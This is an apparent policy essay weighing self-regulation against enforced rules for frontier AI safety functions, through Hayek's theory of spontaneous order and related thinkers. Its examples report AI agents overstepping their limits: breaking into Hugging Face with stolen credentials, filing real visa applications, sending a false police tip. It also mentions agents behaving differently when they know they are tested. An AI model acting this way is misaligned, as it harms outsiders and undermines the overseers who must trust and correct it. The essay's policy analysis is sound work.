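# Which frontier AI safety functions need enforced general rules rather than self-regulation

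## The safety functions at issue and the ways of governing them

Frontier AI governance concerns the rules for the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and who makes and enforces them. An AI model is a computer program that acquires its abilities by training on large amounts of data, rather than by following steps a programmer wrote out. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. The companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are called frontier developers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) defines frontier models as those that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The word "could" matters because developers often cannot tell beforehand what a new model will be able to do, so some precautions have to start before anyone has found a danger.

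These companies already test their models, guard them, publish safety plans and sometimes hold a model back. Much of this is done under self-regulation, meaning safety rules that developers set for themselves, individually or jointly, with no legal penalty for breaking them. Some governments have begun to turn parts of it into law, but people who agree that the risks are real disagree about which parts should be law.

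### How a developer's failure reaches strangers

Most bad products hurt the people who buy them, and those people can stop buying them. Externalities, which are harms to people who had no part in the decision that caused them, are harder to deal with. If a criminal uses a chatbot to plan an attack on a hospital's computers, the patients can't respond by cancelling a subscription, because they aren't the chatbot company's customers.

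Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons to expect such harms from frontier models. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is widely available, and copies can spread quickly, which lets people get round the safeguards. The incidents of 2026 showed that models can also cause harm more directly. Developers now train and test agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser, and some of these agents have acted on other people's computers. In July OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The system had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

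TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four developers disclosed between July and October, and estimates that about half reached an outside party. Its writer co-founded a security company that sells protection against such actions, so the count deserves some caution. Still, the victims listed include an Australian government health portal that had no connection to any AI tests.

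### Nine safety functions

A safety function is a task that keeps a frontier model from doing serious harm. How well developers carry out these tasks affects the size of the risk. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of misuse depends on which safeguards developers install and how they test them, and that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back.

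*Testing for dangerous capabilities* means finding out what a model can do before others discover it. Testers might check whether the model can break into a mock company network, or whether it could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon.

*Safeguards against misuse by users* keep customers from using those abilities to harm others. For example, a developer may train the model to refuse requests for malicious software, and may watch for accounts that keep making them. A trick that gets past such safeguards is called a jailbreak.

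*Containment* keeps a model inside the environment its developer chose during training and testing. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a failure in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August.

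*Security of model weights* protects the model from theft. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold everything the model has learned. They are stored as files, and anyone who copies them and has the hardware can run the model. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that people with access to the weights can remove the safeguards, often with very little computing power. Once weights are stolen, the developer cannot invalidate them as it could a password. A developer might therefore limit which employees and machines can read the files.

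In *disclosure of safety plans and results*, a developer tells outsiders how it plans to handle risks and shares the results of its tests. The usual example is a document with test scores and a description of the safeguards, which the developer posts on the day it releases a model.

*Incident reporting* means telling someone outside the company that something has gone wrong or nearly has. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) count events that could have caused harm as incidents, as well as those that did. Hoefer reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, that the company detected it in late September, and that the police found out in early October. The police complained about the delay.

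In an *independent audit*, someone the developer does not control checks the developer's work. Auditors can examine the model itself or whether the company kept its own rules. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, review internal data and interview staff, and METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

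*Compensation for harm* moves the cost of a failure from the victim to whoever caused it. If a rogue AI agent corrupts a clinic's records, the developer pays to restore them. Compensation comes after the harm, so it counts as a safety function only indirectly, because a company that expects to pay has a reason to take care.

*Pausing or slowing work* means delaying a model's training, release or internal use until adequate precautions are in place. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would postpone the first stage of training its next model from November to January. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the delay was meant to improve protection of the weights and alignment, which means getting the model to behave as people intend. Amodei said that no security incident caused the delay.

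These functions depend on one another. A pause based on a test result is only as good as the test, and testers learn what to look for from incident reports.

### Six ways of governing a function

Each safety function can be governed in a range of ways, from the developer deciding everything to a state official deciding each case.

| Way of governing | Who sets the standard | What a breach can lead to |
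|---|---|---|
| Developer's own policy | The developer | Criticism, lost customers |
| Joint industry commitment | Several developers together | Pressure from the other members |
| Liability in court | Judges and juries, after harm has occurred | Damages to the victim |
| Licensed private regulator | A private body that the state authorises | Loss of certification and its benefits |
| Enforced general rule | The state, in advance, for everyone in the same position | A legal penalty |
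| Case-by-case state permission | An official, for one developer or model | An order to keep the model switched off |

The first two rows are self-regulation. The rest are only roughly ordered, since liability is also law and a large damages award can hurt a company far more than a small fine. Incident reporting is a good example to use across the scale because some version of it exists or is easy to imagine at every step.

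Under a **developer's own policy**, the company decides what counts as an incident, whom to tell and when. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies' safety practices, looked for published frameworks for reporting serious incidents and found none at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Some had made narrower commitments. Anthropic, for instance, had promised to notify the US government if a model needed protections above a certain level on the company's own scale. Practice had changed by October 2026, when Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government.

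That same month, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on such events. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight, and it also defines a near-miss. The guidance gives developers a common vocabulary but leaves each company to choose whether to follow it. A week earlier, a White House task force had said that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents. That demand is harder to place on the scale because it is worded as a rule but, without a penalty, works more like a firm request.

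Under a **joint commitment** to share information, companies can learn from a rival's failure. Through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. They need not tell the public anything. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how the agreement works, and found no public evidence that xAI shared such information with others in the industry. Members can also leave. According to InfoCom's summary, Amodei argues that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk.

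With **liability** alone, nobody has to file a report. The facts come out as evidence if someone who was harmed sues, which requires knowing whom to sue. Near-misses mostly stay hidden because there is no injured person to bring a claim. The threat of damages gives a company a reason to prevent incidents, but also to write down very little about them. Hoefer points out that a frank account of what failed, and of what the engineers knew, is as useful to a plaintiff as to anyone trying to prevent the next failure.

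A **licensed private regulator** could reduce that conflict. In Ball's proposal, the government authorises several competing private bodies, and developers may choose to submit to one of them. If the body certifies that a developer meets a heightened standard of care, the developer gets a safe harbour from lawsuits over what its customers do with the model. The body could require prompt reports of incidents and near-misses as a condition of certification. A developer that didn't want to report could opt out, but it wouldn't get the safe harbour. Ball also thinks an intermediary would be useful because companies that share safety information directly with each other risk breaking antitrust law.

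An **enforced general rule** removes that last option. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires certain frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The state's Attorney General can enforce a civil penalty (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The code of practice under the EU's AI Act gives its signatories 2 to 15 days to report, depending on the incident's severity.

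The enforced version of a safety function can be narrower than the voluntary one, because penalties give companies a reason to contest how an incident is defined. A California State Assembly committee analysis records that amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. The Californian duty may therefore exclude some close calls that the voluntary federal guidance covers.

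Under **case-by-case permission**, the report goes to an official who decides whether the model may run at all. The US government did something close to this in June 2026, after a company it trusted told it of a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable 5. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, unless they had an export licence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern, and said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The government withdrew the order on 30 June. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), the Commerce Secretary wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve"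 Fable 5, but neither side detailed what technical changes had secured the reversal.

This step is attractive because officials could act within days. But another developer could not tell from the episode what would happen to its own model if it reported a similar flaw, and a developer that fears a shutdown may hesitate to report one.

### General rules, licences and commands

A general rule is one that the state announces in advance and that applies alike to all persons and future cases of a kind. The Californian reporting duty names no company, but the June directive named two models that belonged to one company, which makes it a command. A rule can still be general if it covers only a handful of firms today, provided that any firm that later grows to the same size comes under it too. A licensing requirement makes an activity unlawful until an official allows it. It works almost like a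 general rule if the official must grant a licence to anyone who meets published conditions, though the developer still has to wait. If the official weighs each application on its merits, licensing works like a series of commands. The economist Friedrich Hayek built much of his theory of law on the difference between general rules and commands. A general rule can be broad or detailed. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a broad requirement that systems "should be safe and secure" with one that prescribes a particular test protocol, and either could bind every developer alike.

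### Why "regulation or none" is the wrong choice to offer

Nine functions with six possible arrangements each make about ten million combinations (6⁹), and more if a function can have two arrangements at once. "No regulation" and "full state control" cover very few of these. Schuett and colleagues similarly go through nine safety practices one at a time and conclude that the right level of specificity may differ between them and change over time.

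Existing laws mix the steps. SB 53 lets developers design their own risk management but requires them to disclose it, an approach described by the title of Singer, Ziosi and colleagues' paper *Trust but Verify* (2026). American states also enforce different functions. *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (Tam, 2026) lists annual compliance audits in Illinois from 2028, while Connecticut enforces only internal channels for reporting risks and protection for whistleblowers.

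Developers also agree on some safety functions and disagree on others. *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, compares the proposals that the two companies sent to California in October 2026. Both want wider incident reporting and independent technical evaluation, but they disagree on how to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic would let the state's Attorney General ask a court to suspend it, while OpenAI would require developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arises.

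## What Hayek's account of spontaneous order requires of the law

Friedrich Hayek argued that much of the useful order in society has no designer. If the same is true of AI safety, developers could arrive at good practice with little help from a legislature. But Hayek also thought that such order depends on a certain kind of law, and he named several dangers that he would not leave to the market.

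### Orders that grow and orders that somebody makes

In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek defines an order as a state of affairs in which people who know one part can form mostly correct expectations about the rest. A baker expects flour to arrive and a miller expects to sell it, though neither has seen a plan for the whole bread trade. Such an order can arise in two ways. In an organisation, or *taxis*, somebody arranges the parts for a purpose, as a general arranges an army for battle. In a spontaneous order, or *kosmos*, the pattern arises from many people following rules while pursuing their own purposes. Sternberg (2025), in *Spontaneous Order*, a paper for a free-market think tank in London, calls this "the unintended coordination of intentional action". One of her examples is language, which developed over time from people's solutions to particular problems of communication, without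 anybody planning it.

Hayek illustrates spontaneous order with a crystal. A chemist can't make one by setting each atom in its place, but can create the conditions in which the atoms arrange themselves. A spontaneous order can make use of far more facts than any one mind could hold, but whoever sets the conditions can predict only the general shape of the result, and can't control the details without disturbing the process that produces it.

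Hayek classes firms and corporations with government as organisations, meaning made orders within the wider spontaneous order of society. A frontier developer's policy for testing its models is therefore no more spontaneous than a government department's staff manual. Joint commitments aren't spontaneous either. Sternberg says that even a self-policing trade association is a product of deliberate design, and the information-sharing agreement at the Frontier Model Forum fits that description.

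The practices that grow up among developers could be spontaneous. For example, one company might publish its test results on the day it releases a model. A rival might do the same because business customers have begun to ask for the results, and a third company might find a clearer format, which the others then adopt. The resulting custom would have emerged without anyone choosing it for the industry. Such a custom need not be good, though. Hayek points out that perfectly regular behaviour can produce disorder, and gives the example of people who try to kill everyone they meet. Developers' behaviour would also be regular if they all cut their testing short whenever a rival announced a release date.

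Hayek thinks an order could remain spontaneous even if someone had deliberately written all its rules, because the outcome would still depend on circumstances that the rule-maker could not know. People follow many rules out of habit or because they face similar situations. But they "may have to be made to obey" others, since each person would gain by ignoring them while everyone depends on the rest to keep them. Enforcing these rules usually takes a government, which Hayek compares to a factory's maintenance crew that keeps the machinery running but does not choose what the factory makes.

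Barry (1982), in *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order*, raises the problem of whether the universal rules that support Hayek's market order arise spontaneously or need some conscious design. Whatever the answer, Hayek allows for designed rules, so an appeal to spontaneous order can't by itself exclude an enforced AI safety rule.

### The knowledge problem

Hayek's best-known argument against central direction is about knowledge. In his earlier book *The Road to Serfdom*, he concedes that a single board could run an economy simple enough for it to survey all the relevant facts. Real economies are too complex for that, so the people who know the local facts have to make the decisions. Prices coordinate these decisions. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and a manufacturer can use less of it without knowing why it is scarce. Hayek compares the manufacturer to an engineer watching a few dials.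 Sternberg adds that faster computers wouldn't remove the problem, because the knowledge is scattered among people, changes as they react to each other, and includes know-how that an observer can't reliably detect.

Safety work at a frontier developer depends partly on local knowledge. An engineer who runs a test environment may know that its mock websites often fail to load, and that the model behaves oddly when they do. A regulator who wrote detailed settings for such environments would probably be addressing outdated problems.

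Hayek also argues that people can usually see what a restriction achieves, but nobody can identify the useful things others would have done without it. He thinks legislators who judge each restriction separately by its foreseeable results will therefore sacrifice freedom almost every time.

The knowledge problem is a strong objection to officials directing particular actions but a much weaker one to general rules, because people use their own knowledge when they apply a rule. A duty to keep AI agents out of strangers' computers leaves engineers free to decide how to do it. The argument also relies on prices, which reflect a harm only if the person who causes it has to pay for it. Anthropic could not have learned from any market price that its model was filing visa applications with the State Department.

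### Rules of just conduct and commands

Hayek also gives Greek names to the two kinds of law that correspond to his two kinds of order. *Nomos* consists of rules of just conduct, which set out what people may not do to each other, apply to an unknown number of future cases, and serve no particular plan of the ruler's. *Thesis* is law made to run an organisation, above all the government itself. Modern legislatures issue both and call both "law", and Hayek blames this confusion for the return of arbitrary government.

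He illustrates the difference with a tribal chief. When the chief enforces the tribe's customs, people can challenge him by denying that the custom exists. When he directs a hunt, his orders depend on his own plan, and he may send one man to the river and another to the hill.

Hayek objects to commands that single out people who are otherwise acting on their own plans under general rules, though he accepts commands on a hunt or inside a company. Each person has adjusted to what the others are doing, and an official who changes one action doesn't know what else depends on it. The US order of June 2026 may be an example, since by Anthropic's account a ban aimed at foreign nationals cut off every customer.

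Hayek counts a rule as general only if it meets several tests. People must be able to know it in advance. *The Road to Serfdom* describes the rule of law as government bound by "rules fixed and announced beforehand", and Hayek's later work adds that a new rule should apply only to future conduct. The rule must also apply equally to everyone, or at least to whole classes of people. It must not single out particular persons, so it can't name a specific company. By the same reasoning, it shouldn't set conditions that only one known company could ever meet.

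The rule must also bind the government that makes it. Hayek recalls James Madison's belief that any law the House of Representatives could make would apply fully to its own members and their friends. A containment rule for companies should also cover any government department that trains or runs frontier models.

A law that made everyone practise the same religion could pass all of these tests. Hayek therefore limits rules of just conduct to actions towards others. They don't cover what someone does alone, or what several people do by agreement without affecting anyone else. They also allow some harms to others. A developer may launch a product knowing that this will ruin a competitor, but may not let its agent delete the competitor's files.

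Frontier safety laws raise a difficulty about equal application because they cover a handful of companies and exempt millions of others. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek argued that a law may single out a class if most people inside the class and most people outside it favour the distinction. He considered the distinction a privilege if only insiders favour it and discrimination if only outsiders do.

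Hayek's criterion is hard to apply when the class has about five members, but it helps identify one suspicious pattern. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* reports that OpenAI's chief executive encouraged the Senate to license advanced models in 2023. The head of Stability AI, a smaller competitor, warned that such regulation would entrench the established firms. By Hayek's criterion, a licensing rule that the largest developers want and smaller ones fear looks like a privilege, even if it would also make people safer.

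### How rules evolve, and why some need correction

Hayek thinks the basic rules of property and contract evolved without anyone designing them. Different groups happened to follow different customs, and the groups whose customs let people cooperate more effectively tended to prevail, so their customs spread. Their members didn't need to know why the customs worked. Sternberg gives the example of cassava, a staple food that contains cyanide. People discovered safe ways of preparing it by accident, and the groups that kept to them were more likely to survive and pass them on.

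Judges then refine the customs. When two people disagree about what a custom requires, a judge asks what each could reasonably have expected and states a rule that would settle similar disputes. This process can begin without a state. Merchants developed their own rules at ports and fairs, and Hayek accepts that a group can enforce its rules through opinion and by shutting out those who break them. This is probably the part of his theory most favourable to self-regulation. But a cheated merchant could refuse to trade with the cheat again, whereas the Philadelphia police, who received a false tip from an Anthropic model, could not respond this way because they had no trade with the company to withdraw.

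Hayek also explains why a legislature may have to correct law that has grown up in this way. Precedents can lead judges into a dead end, because each decision builds on the last. Case law also adapts slowly, which matters when the circumstances are wholly new. Court cases often take years, so the developer may have replaced the model in dispute by the time a judge rules. A judge who sees that a settled rule is wrong can't replace it without being unfair to people who relied on it, but a legislature can announce a new rule that applies only from then on.

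Hayek thinks the law most often needs correction because it is biased. One side largely shaped the law between landlord and tenant, between master and servant, and more recently between organised business and its customers. Something similar could happen if courts or officials came to treat the usual practice among AI developers as the standard of good conduct, because the third parties who bear the external costs take no part in forming that practice.

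According to *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order*, Carl Menger, a nineteenth-century economist in the same tradition as Hayek, held that a law's value depends on its usefulness, whatever its origin, and that legislation had often improved on common law.

### Dangers that classical liberals would not leave to the market

Hayek said he was not arguing for leaving things as they are. In *The Road to Serfdom* he accepts bans on certain poisonous substances, special precautions in their use, limits on working hours and sanitary requirements. These measures raise the cost of production, but he thinks they may be well worth it. He requires that a restriction affect all potential producers equally and that the state not use it to control prices or quantities indirectly. If it meets those conditions, the only question is whether its advantages exceed its social costs.

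Hayek makes a different argument about factory smoke and deforestation than about poisons, where the question is whether a precaution is worth its cost. The price system fails in the case of smoke because nobody can effectively charge the factory's owner for the damage to the neighbours. Hayek says that people must then find a substitute for the price mechanism, and he names direct regulation by authority. He adds that this is no reason to suppress competition where it can work. He also considers the prevention of fraud, including the exploitation of ignorance, an essential task for legislation. On that ground alone, the law could punish a developer for publishing false test results.

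Hayek's later books keep these exceptions but add more warnings. In *The Constitution of Liberty* he allows general rules about techniques of production, though he expects them to be wise only in exceptional cases, because they raise costs and restrict experiments. He also accepts limiting the sale of poisons and firearms to qualified people, as long as anyone qualified can claim permission and enforce the claim in an independent court. The third volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* takes a similar view of certification and the sale of other dangerous goods, such as explosives. Anyone who meets the published standard must have a legal right to the certificate, so that officials can't use certification to limit supply.

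In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith defended laws that obliged builders to put party walls between adjoining houses to stop fires from spreading. He admitted that these laws violated natural liberty, but thought them justified because a few people's use of their liberty could endanger the security of the whole society.

He defended two banking rules on the same ground, that banks should not issue notes for very small sums and that they should pay the holder of a note immediately on demand. He thought that with those rules in place, the state could safely leave banking free in every other respect.

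John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the state could rightly ban poison if people bought it only to commit murder, but that people also buy it for useful purposes. Requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase would make it expensive and sometimes impossible for them to get. Mill preferred a warning label and a register in which the seller records the buyer's name and address, the date, the amount and the stated purpose. A murderer could still buy poison, but would find it harder to escape detection. Frontier models raise the same difficulty, because the ability to find flaws in a hospital's software can help both the people who repair it and the people who attack it.

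These precedents apply less well to AI because frontier developers often can't tell what a new model will be able to do, whereas everyone already knew that arsenic kills and that fire spreads from house to house. Smith, Mill and Hayek show that someone who values liberty can accept preventive rules, but that doesn't mean anyone knows the right ones for AI.

### Whether errors have to be visible and survivable

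The Daily Economy calls Hayek's argument "decisive" when applied to AI. It argues that users supply billions of queries and millions of corrections, and that a company loses users if it doesn't respond to their complaints. It says the market can correct AI's errors faster than an agency could because they "become visible instantly", and that civil courts can deal with new kinds of harm. The article accepts regulation where someone demonstrably uses AI as a weapon of war or modifies it for crime. It credits governments with regulating nuclear weapons successfully and blames them for freezing nuclear power. But the same frontier model can be both a useful civilian technology and a weapon.

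The claim about visible errors applies better to chatbots than to agents. If a chatbot gives a foolish answer, the user sees it, but Anthropic took weeks to notice that its model had given the police a false tip.

The Daily Economy's claim rests on a more general argument that people can learn better rules from experience only if they can see their errors and survive them. Sternberg presents AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, as a case of spontaneous order. It became the strongest chess player in history after about nine hours of learning by trial and error in games against itself. This training fully met both conditions, because each game had a clear result and a loss did no harm.

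Human customs evolved under worse conditions. The cassava example suggests that people don't always have to understand their errors for customs to improve, as long as groups with worse methods do worse. But this is a terrible way to learn, because people are poisoned in the process. It also requires that some groups escape the error and carry on the better custom, and that the group making the error suffers for it. If cassava eaters could have passed the poison on to a neighbouring tribe, careless preparation would have saved them work and might have spread.

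Frontier AI may not meet these requirements. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so there are few experiments to compare, and the companies may all make the same mistake. When a failure hurts strangers, the careless company may still keep the time and money it saved. In the worst case, such as an attack with an engineered disease, there might be no unaffected group left to learn from it. Other errors are much easier to handle. If a model refuses harmless requests, the developer's own customers complain, and the developer can change it.

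Hayek's work also supports the opposite lesson to The Daily Economy's. A reader who starts from his account of the price system will expect the market to correct AI developers. But Hayek also named factory smoke as a case where direct regulation has to replace the price mechanism, and a reader who starts from that passage will ask who bears the harm from developers' failures. Hayek's admirers don't always follow him on regulation. Sternberg lists climate change and public health among the areas where government is most likely to use complexity as a reason for coercive regulation, and recommends opposing it.

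Sternberg offers evidence that people can manage shared risks by themselves. The economist Elinor Ostrom found systems around the world that let people use common pastures, fisheries and forests sustainably, and on Sternberg's account they did so better than state regulation. This is important evidence for self-regulation, but people who share a pasture can usually see each other's animals, and they all lose if the grass dies. Sternberg's other example is a major London road from which planners removed traffic barriers, so that drivers and pedestrians had to watch out for each other. A later survey observed no accidents, and she notes that car speeds had increased by 21 per cent. But serious accidents are rare on most roads, so one survey without an accident is weak evidence about whether the risk fell. A year without a catastrophe would be similarly weak evidence about an AI developer's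 safety.

Even if developers can't learn safely from their own errors, officials may not know what to require of them. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek argued that economists, in imitating the physical sciences, had treated the factors they could measure as if they were the only ones that mattered. He preferred true but imperfect knowledge to exact knowledge that was likely to be false. A safety law would repeat the economists' mistake if it relied on a benchmark score because the score was easy to measure, while the danger came from something no benchmark covered. Bad laws also last. The rule of law requires government's actions to be stable, which lets people plan, but Sternberg observes that this requirement is partly why government is slow to correct itself.

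Hayek's warning applies most strongly to rules that prescribe a method. It applies less to rules that forbid a result or require developers to share what they know, because neither kind requires officials to understand the model better than its developers do.

Hayek's point about hidden costs is also less convincing when a rule is meant to prevent a disaster. Nobody can point to the attack that a precaution prevented, so legislators may underrate the rule's benefits as well as its costs.

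### Five questions for any safety function

The five questions below come from separate arguments by Hayek and the other writers. None of these writers drew up a checklist for AI safety, and the combination is new.

| Question | Where it comes from | Answer that favours an enforced rule |
|---|---|---|
| Do failures hurt outsiders? | Hayek on smoke and deforestation; Smith on party walls | Yes |
| Can others see the failures? | The Daily Economy's claim that AI's errors are visible, turned into a test | No |
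| Can people undo the damage? | An inference from Hayek's account of how rules evolve, which needs survivors | No |
| Does one defector spoil the rest? | Hayek on rules that people may have to be made to obey | Yes |
| Can the duty be written as a general rule? | Hayek on rules announced beforehand, with his later tests of equality and generality | Yes |

The last question matters because a serious danger doesn't guarantee a suitable law. If nobody can describe a precaution except by telling one company what to do with one model, enforcing it means issuing commands. A duty that is easy to write in general terms, such as a rule about the colour of server racks, may also be useless.

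Whether a function needs enforced rules can also change. If developers have to report containment failures, customers, insurers and courts can respond to failures they would otherwise have missed, which may reduce the need for detailed rules about containment itself.

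## The case for self-regulation by developers

Defenders of self-regulation argue that even selfish AI companies have reason to be careful, because customers, investors and rivals can make carelessness expensive. They also argue that the people who build the models will write better-informed standards than a legislature could. The policy analyst Adam Thierer would leave innovators free by default, and the economists Edward Stringham and Peter Leeson have studied groups that kept order with little or no help from a state. In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a similar case for the voluntary promises that the largest American AI companies had signed at the White House two weeks earlier.

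### Permissionless innovation and soft law

Thierer, who works at the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, calls his default permissionless innovation. In his 2014 book of that name, he argues that people should be free to try new technologies and business models without asking for approval. Anyone who wants to stop them would have to make a compelling case that the invention will cause serious harm, and society could deal with lesser problems as they appear. The opposite default, the precautionary principle, makes inventors show that a product is safe before they release it.

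In testimony to a House subcommittee, Thierer (2025) called Europe's approach "regulate-first" and America's "try-first". He also worries about who can afford to comply with rules. A company with a large legal department will get through the paperwork for a new model, while a start-up may give up, so a rule meant to restrain the biggest developers can protect them from competitors.

Thierer's main evidence is the internet. In the 1990s Congress let digital technology grow without a licensing agency, and he credits that choice with America's lead in computing. It probably helped, but the United States also had more venture capital than Europe and one large market with one main language. Going without a licensing agency was also less risky for the early internet than it would be for frontier AI, which might help someone make a biological weapon.

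Permissionless innovation leaves ordinary law in place. Thierer distinguishes between developing AI and using it, and would let states punish harmful uses after the fact under laws that apply to everyone. A landlord who uses a chatbot to turn away tenants because of their race breaks the same law as one who does it in person. This distinction is harder to apply to frontier models, because some agents have got into other people's computers while developers were still testing the agents.

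Where ordinary law leaves a gap, Thierer prefers soft law, such as industry codes, technical standards and government guidance, which sets expectations without legal force. In *Soft Law for Hard Problems* (2018), Ryan Hagemann, Jennifer Huddleston Skees and Thierer argue that technology now changes faster than legislatures can respond, so formal rules arrive late and are hard to remove once they are out of date. A committee of engineers can revise a guideline in weeks. The voluntary federal guidance issued in October 2026 on control incidents is soft law, so if its definition of a near-miss works badly, the agencies can change it without a vote in Congress.

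Thierer is less hands-off about frontier models than his slogan suggests. He asked Congress to block state rules on frontier developers, partly because state officials lack the technical expertise and classified information that federal officials have. He then proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation "oversee frontier model safety and security issues", with more money and authority if Congress wished. He thus accepts that someone outside the companies should oversee developers, and his argument is about which government should do it.

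### Order among brokers and pirates

Stringham argues in *Private Governance* (2015) that a market can work without a state ready to enforce contracts. In seventeenth-century Amsterdam, the authorities banned several kinds of share dealing, and courts would not enforce the banned contracts. Traders went on making them and usually paid what they owed, because nobody would deal again with a trader who defaulted. Brokers in eighteenth-century London met in coffeehouses and wrote defaulters' names on a board. Some of them later rented their own coffeehouse to keep unreliable people out, and their club grew into the London Stock Exchange.

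Stringham also gives a modern example, the online payment company PayPal. In its early years, PayPal was losing millions of dollars a month to fraudsters, many of them abroad and beyond the practical reach of American police. Its engineers wrote software that flagged suspicious payments for staff to examine. Stringham sees this as successful private governance. A business that runs a market makes more money if people can trust the market, so it supplies the rules and the policing itself.

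In *The Invisible Hook* (2009), Leeson turns to pirates, a harder case because they were criminals and could not sue each other. Yet many crews agreed on written articles before a voyage, elected their captain, and gave another officer control of the food and loot so that the captain could not abuse his position. They also compensated injured crewmates. Because even criminals managed this, Leeson thinks people underestimate how well ordinary groups can govern themselves. In *Anarchy Unbound* (2014), he adds that self-governance should be compared with the government people would actually get, which may be corrupt or incompetent.

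This is good evidence that companies could write and keep sensible rules for their dealings with each other, but much weaker evidence that the rules would protect anyone else. PayPal was losing money to the fraud, and defaulters were cheating the London brokers themselves. The pirates' articles protected the pirates, and the crews of the ships they robbed had no vote on those rules.

### How companies could hold each other to a standard

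The simplest way to punish a careless developer is to stop buying from it. Suppose a company's agent deletes a customer's files and the news gets out. A bank choosing between that company's model and a rival's expects another such failure, so it picks the rival's. Investors foresee the lost sales and pay less for the company's shares. To avoid these losses, managers spend more on containment in advance. Townhall (2026), a conservative American news site, relies on this mechanism when it says that lawsuits, lost customers, collapsing trust and investor backlash will enforce the companies' promises.

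Investors' behaviour in September 2026 gave this argument mixed support. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which is costly for a company. But Anthropic, in its leaked prospectus, described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders can lose no more than the price of their shares, however large the catastrophe, so share prices may respond strongly to the risk of losing customers but only weakly to the risk of a disaster.

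Companies can also threaten each other with exclusion from a club. For this to work, the club has to offer something its members want, make it conditional on good conduct, detect violations, and be willing to expel violators. The London brokers could do this because every broker wanted to be in the room where the others traded. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, could similarly withhold benefits from a company that conceals its own incidents. It would do better to withhold something that matters only commercially, such as the right to advertise membership, than its warnings about new jailbreaks, because losing those would leave the least careful developer even less safe.

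With private certification, a specialist publishes a standard and tests products against it. A hospital that can't judge a model's security for itself can look for the certifier's mark. The certifier has a reason to be strict, because certifying one dangerous product would make its mark less valuable. But developers pay for the tests and may look for a lenient certifier. The scheme works better if somebody who would have to pay for a mistake, such as an insurer, decides which certifiers to trust.

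Shared standards can also start more informally. For example, one developer might find that its agents behave better when they know they are being tested, which makes the results misleading, and work out a way to hide the clues. It would share the method through the Forum, which would compare it with other developers' methods and publish a common version. The others would adopt that version because it is less work than inventing their own, and customers would come to expect it. This process works well when every developer benefits from following the same standard, as with a common definition of a near-miss. But when a standard is expensive to follow, each company would like its rivals to follow it while it saves the money, so the standard needs to be backed by reputation, exclusion or certification.

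### When care pays

Economists model the temptation to cut corners as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice again and again. Suppose two developers decide before each new AI model whether to take care or cut corners. If both take care, each earns R, and if both cut corners, each earns P. If only one cuts corners, it saves time and money and earns T, the highest payoff, while the careful developer earns the lowest.

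In a single round, both companies would cut corners. In a repeated game, each can promise to take care as long as the other does, and to be careless permanently if the other cheats. Whether the promise works depends on δ, which is how much a company values the next round's earnings relative to this round's. If δ is 0.8, a dollar in the next round is worth 80 cents now.

Taking care for ever is worth R/(1−δ). Cheating is worth T once and then P in every later round, or T + δP/(1−δ). Care therefore pays if

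δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With R = 3, T = 5 and P = 1, a developer does at least as well by taking care as by cheating if δ is at least 0.5. At δ = 0.8, taking care gives a total payoff of 15, compared with 9 for cheating.

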